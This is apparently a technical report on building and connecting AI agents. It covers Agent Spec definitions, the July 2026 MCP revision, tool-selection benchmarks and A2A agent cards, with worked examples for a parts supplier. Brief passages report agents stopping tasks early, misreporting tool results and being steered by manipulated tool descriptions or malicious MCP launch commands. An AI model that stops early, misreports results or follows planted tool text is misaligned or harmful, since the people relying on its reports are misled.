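In a revised version of the paper, Fleming and colleagues tested the semantic layer on general-knowledge questions with several possible readings and on flight bookings with missing details. On the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35% when it had to guess, 44% when it could choose to ask for clarification, and 52% with the semantic layer. On the bookings, the corresponding scores were 0%, 67% and 72%. The paper's headline gain of 13 to 72 percentage points is relative to guessing, and the gain over a model that could ask was 5 to 13 points.

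A further test removed the list of possible meanings from the context. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 51% to 35%, but accuracy on the bookings stayed at 72%, because a model can notice a missing airline without a list of airlines. The reply "400 available" is more like an ambiguous question, because no field is empty and a check for missing details would miss the problem. All these results come from single runs with a simulated partner that always gave the right clarification, so they probably overstate how well the layer would work with real partners.

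### Can one part change while the others stay the same?

Modules and layers are both meant to let engineers replace one part of a system without changing the rest or making the system work less well. Network layers come close to allowing this, because an email program needs the layers below it only to deliver data, and engineers can easily check whether the data arrived. Replacing an agent's model is much harder because no specification fully describes what the rest of the agent relies on the model to do.

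Fleming and colleagues ran the same protocol with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Gemma 4, a weaker model. The connection mostly worked with both. They needed the same number of calls, although Gemma failed outright on 3–7% of the general-knowledge questions because of malformed responses or timeouts. Accuracy changed more, falling from 52% with Sonnet to 38% with Gemma on the ambiguous questions and rising from 72% to 88% on the ambiguous bookings. Some of this may come from wording, since the scoring only checked whether the model's answer contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained the model's. The design is another reason to expect such changes, because the semantic layer in these tests used the LLM to judge whether a detail was clear. Replacing the model therefore also changed the layer that was supposed to be separate from it.

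The designs in LLM-Agent-UMF have similar hidden dependencies. In one, Ben Hassouna and colleagues add the security module of LLMSafeGuard to another agent and expect no conflicts. This module checks candidate text while the LLM is writing and rejects unsafe candidates. It has access to those candidates because the design uses Llama 3.1 8B, which a team can run on its own computers. The module could not work this way with a hosted model that returned only finished text. Another design requires training the LLM to write tool calls in the format its core-agents expect, and a new model would need the same training.

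The code and prompts around a model, often called a harness, also depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. According to *Decouple Agent Brain from Hands for Scale*, a summary of the post, the later Claude Opus 4.5 did not need the resets. Switching from the newer model to the older one could do more damage than leaving unneeded resets in place. If the manufacturer built the planner around Opus 4.5 and then switched to Sonnet 4.5, the planner might order the bearings and stop before booking the truck, without any error message.

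Anthropic divided its Managed Agents service into parts according to what needs to run or change separately. As *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains, the harness calls the model, a sandbox runs code, and a session log records every model call, tool call and result. New entries can only go at the end of the log, much like the audit trace that CoALA and LLM-Agent-UMF lack. The model can also start before the sandbox is ready. The summary reports that the median wait for the first token fell by 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. This measured benefit of separating the parts is in speed, and is little evidence of whether a new model would do the task as well. The parts may also be replaceable only by Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports an objection that the service locks users into Anthropic's software kit and format.

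A better model may change which parts an agent needs. Sumers and colleagues expected that longer context windows could make long-term memory less important. The planner's engineers can still replace some parts and test the replacements with simple checks. For example, if they move the delivery records to a new database, they can confirm that the same queries return the same records. But they should treat the model, its prompts and the harness as one part, and rerun complete past orders whenever any of the three changes.

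## Writing one agent definition for several frameworks

Suppose the supplier wants to move its stock agent from CrewAI to LangGraph. A developer would normally have to rewrite it. With the Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec), which Oracle first released in 2025, the developer describes the agent once, in a file that doesn't depend on any framework. Separate software for each framework then turns the file into a running agent.

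Amini and colleagues at Oracle compare their Agent Spec to ONNX, a common format for trained neural networks. ONNX lets a developer train a network in one library, such as PyTorch, and run it in another without rebuilding it.

### The stock agent as a file

An Agent Spec definition is usually a JSON or YAML file. The one below describes a simple stock agent and follows the pattern of the example in Oracle's *How to Execute Agent Spec Across Frameworks*:

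```json
{
  "component_type": "Agent",
  "id": "stock_agent",
  "name": "stock_agent",
  "inputs": [{"title": "warehouse", "type": "string"}],
  "outputs": [],
  "llm_config": {
    "component_type": "VllmConfig",
    "id": "stock_llm",
    "name": "Llama 3.3 70B",
    "url": "SUPPLIER_LLM_ADDRESS",
    "model_id": "meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct"
  },
  "system_prompt": "You answer stock questions for the {{warehouse}} warehouse. Give reserved and unreserved stock separately.",
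  "tools": [{
    "component_type": "ServerTool",
    "id": "get_stock_tool",
    "name": "get_stock",
    "description": "Looks up the stock of one part",
    "inputs": [{"title": "part_number", "type": "string"}],
    "outputs": [
      {"title": "on_shelf", "type": "integer"},
      {"title": "reserved", "type": "integer"}
    ]
  }],
  "agentspec_version": "26.1.2"
}
```

The file has three components: the agent, its connection to an LLM, and a tool. Each component has a type, which determines its other fields. An agent must have an LLM, for example, so software can reject a file without one before anything runs.

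If a component takes in or returns data, its definition lists each input and output with its type. The tool takes a part number, which is a string, and returns two integers. The agent has one input, the warehouse. The double braces in the system prompt mark where the input's value goes, so a supplier with two warehouses can use the same definition for both.

When a developer connects one component's output to another's input, the types have to be compatible. This catches some mistakes, but the rules are loose. Oracle's *Agent Spec specification (version 26.1.2)* allows any type to become a string and a number to become a true-or-false value, with every number except 0 counting as true. A developer could therefore connect `on_shelf` to an input called `available`, and the file would be valid. The planner would then receive `available` as true even if only one bearing was on the shelf.

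If several agents use the same tool, the developer can define it once and refer to it elsewhere by its identifier, as in `{"$component_ref": "get_stock_tool"}`. A reference can also stand for something outside the file. The supplier could keep the addresses of its test and production models in separate files and use the same agent definition with either. When a developer exports a definition, the software also replaces passwords and access keys with references, and whoever loads the file has to supply the real values.

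### Where each tool runs

The file describes `get_stock` but contains no code for looking anything up. Oracle excludes executable code from definitions for security, so that a company can load someone else's file without running that person's code. The tool's type tells the framework where to find the code:

| Type | Where the code runs | Example for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| `ServerTool` | In the same environment as the agent | A function that queries the warehouse database |
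| `ClientTool` | In the program that is using the agent, which sends back the result | A scanner app that counts the bearings on a shelf |
| `RemoteTool` | On another computer, which the framework contacts over the web | The supplier's pricing service |
| `MCPTool` | On a server that uses the Model Context Protocol | A shared parts catalogue |

Version 26.1.0 added a fifth type, `BuiltinTool`, for tools that come with a particular framework, such as a website search. Oracle warns that these tools can make a definition less portable, since each framework has its own set.

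The ban on code also had a loophole. A definition can connect to an MCP server by giving a command that starts it as a program on the local computer, and someone could write a command that deletes files or steals data. According to Oracle's *Changelog*, the software that loads definitions has blocked this kind of connection by default since version 26.1.2, but a developer who trusts a file can allow it.

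### From the file to a running agent

An adapter converts an Agent Spec definition into an agent for one framework. Because `get_stock` is a `ServerTool`, the supplier has to write the function itself and put it in a registry, a list that links tool names to functions:

```python
from pyagentspec.adapters.langgraph import AgentSpecLoader

def get_stock(part_number):
    row = warehouse_db.find(part_number)
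    return {"on_shelf": row.on_shelf, "reserved": row.reserved}

loader = AgentSpecLoader(tool_registry={"get_stock": get_stock})
agent = loader.load_json(stock_agent_file)
```

The loader then does the following:

1. It reads the JSON and creates a Python object for each component. It also checks that the inputs match the rest of the file. The system prompt contains `{{warehouse}}`, so the agent must have an input with that name.
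2. It sets up the framework's own connection to the model, using the model's name and address.
3. It finds the function for `get_stock` in the registry and wraps it as a tool for that framework, with the description and types from the file.
4. It creates an agent from the model connection, the system prompt and the tool.

The supplier's program can then fill in the warehouse and start a conversation. To run the agent on AutoGen instead, the developer installs the AutoGen adapter and replaces `langgraph` with `autogen` in the first line. The function stays the same as long as the new framework also runs Python. Adapters also include an exporter that turns an existing agent into an Agent Spec file.

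A setting in the file has an effect only if the adapter copies it. To teach developers how adapters work, Oracle builds a minimal one for WayFlow, its own framework. This example copies the model's name and address but omits its generation parameters, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the supplier had set the temperature to 0, the agent would still run, but at the framework's default temperature. Oracle's finished adapters cover more settings, but a team that writes its own could easily omit one without seeing an error.

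Sometimes the adapter has to add information missing from the definition. Agent Spec has a single system prompt, with no separate fields for CrewAI's role, goal and backstory. Amini and colleagues found that CrewAI needed extra instructions to set up the agent's task, so the same file can produce a different prompt in CrewAI than in other frameworks.

### Flows

In the stock agent, the model decides when to call `get_stock`. Agent Spec can also describe a flow, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps. A flow is a graph of nodes, each of which might call a tool, prompt an LLM, run a whole agent or choose between branches. Flows are more predictable than agents but less flexible.

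The planner could use this flow to buy the bearings:

1. A tool node checks whether a supplier has enough stock.
2. A branching node reads the result. If it is "enough", the flow goes on to place the order. If it is "short", the flow checks the next supplier. For any other result, it asks an employee.
3. A tool node places the order.

In Agent Spec, control edges determine which node runs next, and separate data edges determine where each node gets its inputs. The part number has to reach both the stock check and the order, so the developer draws a data edge from the start of the flow to each of them, even though the order is several steps later.

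Each branch can lead to only one next node, but several data edges can lead to the same input, which receives the value from whichever source ran last. If the planner checks supplier A and then supplier B, and both checks send a supplier's name to the order node, the order goes to B. A developer can also leave out the data edges. Outputs then go to any input with the same name, which is quicker to write but makes it easier to overwrite a value by accident.

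A branching node only matches exact values, so it cannot compare numbers. The rule "if the supplier has fewer than 400, try the next one" therefore has to go into the stock-check tool or an LLM's prompt. If it goes into the tool, the number 400 may not appear anywhere in the definition, and a developer who moves the flow to another framework also has to move the tool's code.

The agents in a flow also share one conversation. Oracle warns developers not to use sub-agents to keep information separate, because a sub-agent that calls an outside model may send that model the entire conversation.

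### One definition on four frameworks

Amini and colleagues tested whether the same definition works equally well on different frameworks. They ran it on WayFlow, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, with the same model and tools each time, and used three benchmarks:

- SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 factual questions. The agent could browse the web.
- BIRD-SQL has 1,534 questions that the agent has to turn into database queries. It had a tool to check that a query would run, and another that gave it room to think between steps.
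- τ²-Bench simulates customer service. GPT-4.1 played a shop's customer, and the benchmark scored both what the agent did and what it told the customer.

All the agents in the table below choose their own steps. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark and model | WayFlow | LangGraph | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 77.6 | 54.9 | 82.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 mini | 79.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 81.1 |
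| BIRD-SQL, GPT-4.1 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| τ²-Bench retail, GPT-4.1, one attempt | 64.7 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
| τ²-Bench retail, GPT-4.1, all of four attempts | 43.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 38.6 |
| τ²-Bench retail, GPT-4.1 mini, one attempt | 60.1 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 51.5 |

BIRD-SQL is a weak test of portability. The best and worst frameworks were only 0.6 points apart, or about nine questions. Amini and colleagues explain that writing a query takes few steps, so the frameworks have little chance to diverge. The agent's tools also seem to have made no difference, since GPT-4.1 scored 54.4% with a single prompt and no tools.

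On SimpleQA Verified, AutoGen scored 27 points below CrewAI with Llama, a gap much too large to be chance. With 1,000 questions, luck would rarely move a score by more than about three points. Differences in how models call tools explain part of the gap. Some models return a tool request in a dedicated format that the framework can read directly. With others, the framework has to explain a format in the prompt and then find the request in the model's text. AutoGen did not support the second method, and Amini and colleagues say this hurt its results with Llama.

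But AutoGen was also 13 points behind CrewAI with GPT-4.1 mini, so tool calling can't explain the whole gap. Amini and colleagues suggest that AutoGen does worse with a single agent because its developers designed it for teams of agents. Another possible cause is that AutoGen stops after one round of tool calls by default, which would leave the agent with fewer searches. That would fit with AutoGen giving the fastest answers with Llama, but the paper doesn't report whether the adapter kept this default.

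On τ²-Bench, Amini and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to prompts. Each framework wraps the system prompt in its own instructions and has its own way of requesting tools from the model. They also think CrewAI did badly because it is built for agents that complete a task together, while this benchmark requires a conversation with a customer. These explanations are plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that separates them, such as having every framework send exactly the same prompt.

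The differences are large enough to matter to a company that wants to change frameworks. Moving the customer service agent from AutoGen to CrewAI lowered its success rate by 11 points with GPT-4.1. On LangGraph, replacing GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini lowered it by about the same amount. CrewAI was also the best framework for answering factual questions but the worst for customer service, so the supplier couldn't choose a framework from a general ranking.

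Speed also varied, with CrewAI averaging 12.2 seconds per BIRD-SQL question and the other three between 5.7 and 7.2 seconds. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Current models may be less sensitive to how a framework words its prompts, which would narrow some of the gaps in accuracy.

### Is the behaviour consistent?

Amini and colleagues are right that all four frameworks loaded the Agent Spec definition and ran the agent, which saves a developer a lot of rewriting. They also describe the results as "confirming consistent behavior", but a customer service agent that succeeds 73.5% of the time on one framework and 62.5% on another is not consistent in any way that would matter to a customer. Even on BIRD-SQL, the paper gives only total scores, so the frameworks may have answered different questions correctly.

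The later conference version, *Open Agent Specification* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2026), describes the results differently. Its abstract reports that frameworks "differ meaningfully in accuracy, latency, and execution behavior" even with the same definition, and presents Agent Spec mainly as a way to compare frameworks fairly. This fits the evidence better, because a shared definition rules out differences in how developers wrote each agent. It still doesn't separate a framework from its adapter, so a low score for CrewAI could come from CrewAI or from the software that converted the file.

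The agents behave differently partly because Agent Spec defines an agent less exactly than ONNX defines a neural network. An ONNX file describes a network as a series of mathematical operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and each operation has one correct result apart from small rounding errors. Oracle leaves it to each framework to describe the available tools to the model, make the model return data in the right structure, and decide when to pause for human approval. Two frameworks can therefore follow the specification and still send the model different prompts.

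This also limits what a conformance test can show. Agent Spec has a conformance suite, which tests whether a framework runs components such as agents, tools and branches correctly. The tests can work well for a branch. If the stock check returns "short", the flow must go to the next supplier, and a program can confirm that it did. But an agent could pass a test with a simple request and still do worse on real ones because of the extra text in its prompt.

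A shared definition solves only part of the carrier's move from AutoGen to the Microsoft Agent Framework. Oracle added an adapter for the new framework in version 26.1.2, so the carrier can load its delivery agent there. But Agent Spec has no standard field for how many rounds of tool calls an agent may make, so the agent could still book a truck without stopping first. The carrier can guard against this by setting `requires_confirmation` to true on the booking tool. The framework should then ask for approval before each booking, and the carrier should test that it does.

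### What did not carry over

Amini and colleagues tested the flows only on WayFlow and LangGraph because AutoGen and CrewAI could not run them. For SimpleQA Verified, their flow broke hard questions into parts, searched for each part and checked the answer. With GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 88.1% on WayFlow and 85.3% on LangGraph, 9 to 10 points higher than the agent on the same frameworks. It took about 23 seconds per question, while the agent took 5 or 6. On BIRD-SQL, a flow that planned, wrote and reviewed each query did slightly better than the agent.

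The more accurate design was therefore less portable. Oracle's changelog lists no support for flows in the AutoGen or CrewAI adapters up to version 26.1.2. If the manufacturer described its planner as a flow, it could move the planner from LangGraph to WayFlow, but to move it to CrewAI, a developer would have to rewrite the fixed branches as instructions for the model.

The 2025 paper also listed memory, planning, data storage and remote agents as possible extensions. Oracle had added the last two by version 26.1.2, so a definition could include a database and a remote agent that the framework contacts through the Agent2Agent protocol. It could also tell the framework to summarise long conversations. Oracle still leaves memory and planning for future versions. If the stock agent has learned over several months which customers often change their orders, that knowledge stays in the old framework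 unless the supplier moves it separately.

Adapters can lag behind the specification. Version 26.1.0, released on January 16, 2026, according to the Python package index PyPI, introduced the "swarm", a group of agents that can pass a conversation to one another. The LangGraph adapter could not convert a swarm until version 26.1.2. A team should therefore check that the adapter it plans to use supports every component in its agent definition.

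Version numbers don't reliably show what has changed. Under Oracle's rules, a release that changes only the last number can contain security fixes and clarifications but not new features. Yet version 26.1.2 added databases, a new type of node and several adapters, and its changelog lists four breaking changes. If a file has no version number, the software assumes the latest one. The supplier should state the version in its file, keep the same version of the adapter, and rerun its tests before upgrading either one.

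### AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and other formats

Agent Spec has at least one direct competitor, *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026), which proposes another JSON format for describing agents. ADL includes an agent's tools and settings, as Agent Spec does, but also its permissions and how sensitive its data is. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit and that has no official standing.

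Two other formats are much simpler because they contain mainly instructions. AGENTS.md is a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a software project. Oracle added one to the Agent Spec project, which gives the project's build and test commands and code style rules. An Agent Skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of task, in a file called SKILL.md. Playbooks' *oracle-agent-spec skill*, for example, starts with a name and a short description, then gives guidance on writing Agent Spec definitions. The description helps an agent decide when the skill is relevant.

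Instructions in ordinary language are easy to move between frameworks because any capable model can read them. Apache Magpie's *Adding a new agent harness* explains how one open-source project uses the same skill files with several agent programs. A developer who adds a new program must still configure it to find the files. Some programs also let Magpie check each action before the agent carries it out, while others have to rely on the operating system for protection. So an agent could read the same instruction in two programs, but only one program might stop the agent from violating it.

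Neither format specifies which model to use, what types of data a tool returns or which step comes next. The supplier could use a skill to explain to any of its agents how its staff count reserved bearings. The supplier would still need Agent Spec, or a framework's own code, to connect the agent to `get_stock` and to make sure the stock check happens before the order.

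## Connecting agents to tools through a common protocol

An Agent Spec file can name the tool `get_stock`, but the supplier still has to connect it to the warehouse database. If the supplier's sales assistant and billing agent need stock figures too, developers may build the same connection three times. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the supplier builds one connection that any compatible agent application can use.

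### Host, client and server

MCP gives each program one of these roles:

- The host is the application that contains the model. Here it is the program that runs the stock agent. It keeps the conversation and controls which connections the agent has.
- A client is a component of the host that communicates with exactly one server. A host that uses two servers has two clients.
- A server gives access to something outside the host, such as the warehouse database. It can run on the same computer or be reached over the web.

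According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation. The warehouse server therefore receives a part number but not the planner's message about Friday's deadline.

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts, which differ in who chooses to use them. The model chooses when to call a tool. The host application chooses when to add a resource, such as a price list, to the model's context. A user picks a prompt, a ready-made template, perhaps from a menu. The stock agent mostly needs tools, because it answers other agents and has no user to pick prompts.

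### One call to the warehouse database

Suppose the planner asks the stock agent for 400 bearings.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which defines the arguments. The supplier's developers have decided what is on this list.
2. The host puts the tool definitions in the model's prompt. It can leave some out.
3. The model chooses `get_stock` and fills in the part number.
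4. The host decides whether to allow the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person should always be able to refuse one, but doesn't require it. The supplier might let stock checks run unattended and have a clerk approve orders.
5. The client sends the request below.
6. The server checks the arguments and the caller's permissions, queries the database and returns the result.
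7. The host adds the result to the prompt, and the model decides what to tell the planner.

This is the request in step 5, without the login details. It follows the pattern in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026):

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_stock

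{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_stock",
    "arguments": {"part_number": "BRG-6205"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "stock-agent", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The result might contain `{"on_shelf": 400, "reserved": 150}`. If the developers have published an output schema that requires both numbers, the server must return both, and the client should check that it did. But the model could still ignore the second number and report to the planner that 400 are available.

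MCP separates two kinds of error. If the request names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which a model probably can't fix. If the part number in the request is wrong, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation. The host should show this explanation to the model so it can correct the number and try again.

### The revision of July 2026

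Until July 2026, a client had to open with a handshake to exchange versions and capabilities with the server. A server on the web could then issue a session ID, which the client sent with every later request. Session IDs were awkward for a supplier that ran three copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests across the copies. Either each client had to keep returning to the same copy, or the copies had to share a store of sessions.

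The July 28, 2026 version removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities in the `_meta` field, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can first call `server/discover` to find out what the server supports, but it doesn't have to. The specification is a safer guide to writing requests than the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), whose short example leaves out two required `_meta` fields. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires servers to reject requests without those fields.

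The request above also repeats the method and the tool's name in its headers, so a gateway in front of the server can, for example, limit orders to ten an hour without reading the body. The server has to reject any request whose headers don't match its body. Otherwise, someone could label an order as a stock check to get it past the gateway's limit.

Lists of tools now come with cache hints. One field sets how many milliseconds the list stays fresh, and another sets whether different users may share a stored copy. The supplier might choose five minutes and disallow sharing, since customers with different permissions may see different tools. Servers should also keep the tools in the same order, which helps the model's provider reuse its earlier processing of the prompt.

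Features that only some systems need have become optional extensions, which the client and server each declare. With the Tasks extension, a server can answer a slow call with a task ID, and the client checks back until the work is done. MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form, for the host to display.

### From a session to a basket handle

Suppose the stock agent places orders through a second MCP server, which used to keep a basket in the session. The model called `add_item` with a part number and a quantity, then `place_order` with no arguments. The server used the session ID to find the right basket. Without a session, the server couldn't tell which basket a `place_order` call was for.

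The server now has to return a handle, which is an identifier that the model passes back in later calls:

```text
create_basket()
  returns basket_id = "bsk_a7f3"

add_item(basket_id = "bsk_a7f3", part_number = "BRG-6205", quantity = 250)
  returns items = 1

place_order(basket_id = "bsk_a7f3")
  returns order_id = "ord_5521"
```

The basket itself stays on the supplier's side. If the supplier runs several copies of the server, the copies still need a shared database for baskets, but no longer for sessions.

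*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) argues that handles are often better than hidden sessions because the model can reason about them and pass them between steps. For example, the model could keep one basket for the 250 bearings that can ship today and another for the 150 that have to wait until Thursday. But the model has to copy the handle correctly, and a framework that summarises long conversations might drop it. The server should therefore return a clear error for an unknown or expired basket. It should also check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket, since knowing the handle doesn't prove permission.

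Sometimes a server needs an answer from a person before it can finish. Suppose the order would use up the last unreserved bearings and the supplier wants a clerk to confirm it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The client calls `place_order`.
2. The server returns a result of type `input_required`, with the question for the clerk. It can add a `requestState`, a string that stores what it needs to continue. This ends the first request.
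3. The host shows the question to the clerk.
4. The client calls `place_order` again with the same arguments, the clerk's answer, the unchanged `requestState` and a new request ID.

Any copy of the server can handle the second call. The server can send such questions only if the client has declared support for them, so an agent that runs overnight with no clerk on duty needs another rule for these orders.

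Repeated requests can also cause duplicate orders. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client has to resend the request under a new ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), but the server may already have placed the order. With a basket handle, the server can check whether `bsk_a7f3` has already been ordered and, if so, return the existing order number. MCP doesn't provide this check, so the supplier has to build it.

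### Roots, Sampling and Logging

The July revision also deprecated three older features. They still work, but new software should not use them.

| Feature | What it does | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders it should use | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings |
| Sampling | Lets a server request text from the host's model | A direct connection to a model provider |
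| Logging | Sends the server's log messages through MCP | The program's ordinary error output, or OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording traces |

According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), none of the three deprecated features can be removed before the first revision on or after July 28, 2027. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes twelve months' notice as guaranteed, but the protocol's versioning rules include an exception that allows removal after ninety days. The policy also came too late for developers who relied on sessions, because the revision that introduced it also removed sessions. Those developers had about ten weeks between the release candidate and the final version, though a client and server that both support the older version can keep using it.

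### Offering a service as a tool or as an agent

Park (2026) explains in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* that Sampling made it unclear whether a server was only providing tools or was also directing the model's work. This distinction is also useful to the supplier. The caller's model chooses each step when it uses a tool, whereas a remote agent receives a goal from the caller and chooses the steps itself.

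A tool suits predictable requests such as stock checks, while an agent suits less predictable ones. The supplier also has to consider what information is needed to choose the next step. If the planner will accept equivalent parts or split deliveries, the supplier's answer could depend on whether another customer's reservation can move to next week. The planner's model may not have access to that reservation, so the supplier's own agent has to choose the steps.

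A long job is no longer a good reason to choose an agent over a tool, since the Tasks extension lets a tool run for hours. Using an LLM doesn't make a service an agent either. `get_stock` could use a model to match "the small motor bearing" to a part number and still be a tool, because it takes a fixed input and returns a fixed kind of result.

### Valid calls and correct answers

MCP can ensure that a call is valid, but not that it is correct. If the planner needs part BRG-6205 and the model sends BRG-6250, the server will accept the call because the argument is still a string. Even if the model sends the right part number, it can still misreport the result.

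Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *MCP-Atlas* on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers. Each task offered 15 tools on average and required about four, which the request never named. The best model, Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 40.2%. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored only 44% on MCP-Universe, a 2025 benchmark. Models have probably improved since then, but the two benchmarks' tasks are too different to measure the improvement.

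Bandi and colleagues then used an automated system to find the main cause of each failure:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Invalid arguments | 6.9% |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% |
| No tool call at all | 10.5% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Misunderstanding the task, stopping early or misusing the results | 63.3% |

Better schemas would therefore prevent only a small share of the failures. The newest models in the study made different mistakes from slightly older ones. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41.4% of its failures. GPT-5.5 did so in only 3.6% of its failures, but it combined the tool results incorrectly in 19.8%.

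An answer passes MCP-Atlas if it covers at least 75% of a list of facts, so a pass doesn't mean that the whole answer was correct, either. A stock report could pass with the right part, warehouse and shelf count even if it left out the 150 reserved bearings. Other tool-use benchmarks have weaknesses too. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study in which automatic scoring disagreed with people 18.5% of the time, and repeated runs of one setup differed by up to 18.9 points.

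### Long tool lists

Every tool definition in the prompt takes up space and adds another option for the model to choose from. *HumanMCP* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right tool 98.4% of the time from a list of 10, but about 88% of the time from a list of 100. Newer models may do better than this older, small one. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), accuracy also fell sharply as the number of tools grew, but the tasks with more tools were harder even for agents that didn't use the tools, so the length of the list can't explain the whole drop.

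*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared ordinary MCP, with every definition in the prompt, with "code mode", in which the model writes a short program to call the tools:

| Tools | Plain MCP: success | Tokens per task | Code mode: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 90% | 87,460 | 100% | 4,677 |
| 200 | 90% | 163,969 | 90% | 10,390 |
| 2,000 | 0% (too long for the prompt) | – | 90% | 14,255 |

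There were only ten tasks, so the difference between 90% and 100% is a single task. The token savings are much too large to be chance. With plain MCP, the longer list increased token use long before it lowered the success rate.

Another remedy is a search function that loads tools only when needed, like the one in Anthropic's guide. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) gives the model one tool to search with and another to run whatever it picks. This design worked in six existing applications without changes to them. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), search over 121 tools cut the tokens used for definitions by more than 99%. When the search returned only one tool, it was a correct one 92.1% of the time. But many tasks need several tools, and the search step in *Beyond Plain MCP* found only 65% of the necessary tools in a catalogue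 of 200 and 44% in one of 2,000. A system that relies on search therefore needs a way to reach the full catalogue when the search misses a tool.

The stock agent has only a few tools, so this doesn't affect it much. It would affect the planner if 30 suppliers each offered ten tools. The 200 tool definitions in *Beyond Plain MCP* took about 47,000 tokens, while 58 definitions in an example from *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) took 55,000. At those rates, the planner's 300 tools would add between 70,000 and 285,000 tokens to every model call.

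Many of those tools would also be nearly identical. If all 30 suppliers call theirs `get_stock`, the host has to add something to each name to tell them apart. The model may choose among them based on wording. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites evidence that editing a tool's description can increase its use more than tenfold, which a dishonest supplier could exploit. The manufacturer could avoid both problems by having ordinary code query every supplier that sells the part and giving the model only the replies to compare.

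## Finding another agent and handing it a task

To use the supplier's and the carrier's agents, the planner has to find each one, give it a goal and track its work. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers these steps. Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. In August 2025, IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A. Version 1.0 followed on March 12, 2026. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details.

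### The agent card

An agent card is a JSON file that describes an agent and how to reach it. The owner publishes it at a fixed address, which is the owner's domain followed by `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. If the manufacturer knows the carrier's domain, its software can fetch the card without asking anyone where to look. The carrier's card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Delivery agent",
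  "description": "Finds and books truck deliveries.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
     "url": "https://agents.carrier.example/a2a/rest"},
    {"protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3",
     "url": "https://agents.carrier.example/a2a/jsonrpc"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
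  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book_delivery",
    "name": "Book a delivery",
    "description": "Books space on a truck between two addresses.",
    "tags": ["freight", "booking"],
    "examples": ["Deliver two pallets to Hull on Thursday"]
  }]
}
```

These are the main fields:

- `supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses that accept tasks, in the carrier's order of preference. Each entry has a binding, which is the format that messages travel in. A2A defines three bindings and requires them to offer the same functions. The client takes the first entry it can use.
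- `capabilities` lists optional functions. If the card doesn't declare push notifications, for example, the agent has to answer any request for them with an error.
- `skills` describes the work the agent does, in free text with tags and examples.
- The input and output modes are the types of data that the agent accepts and returns.

A real card also specifies how clients must log in. The card should be public, because a new client can't discover an agent whose card is behind a login. The carrier can list services that only its customers should know about in an extended card, which the server sends only to logged-in clients. The carrier can also sign its card so that clients can detect changes.

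A card at the right address may still be invalid. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers with a card, 258 of which conform to version 1.0. An engineer can view a card by typing `a2a card get` and the agent's address in the official command-line client, described in A2A Protocol's *Meet the A2A CLI* (2026). Earlier clients had different commands and output formats, so a script written for one didn't work with another.

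### Finding an agent at an unknown address

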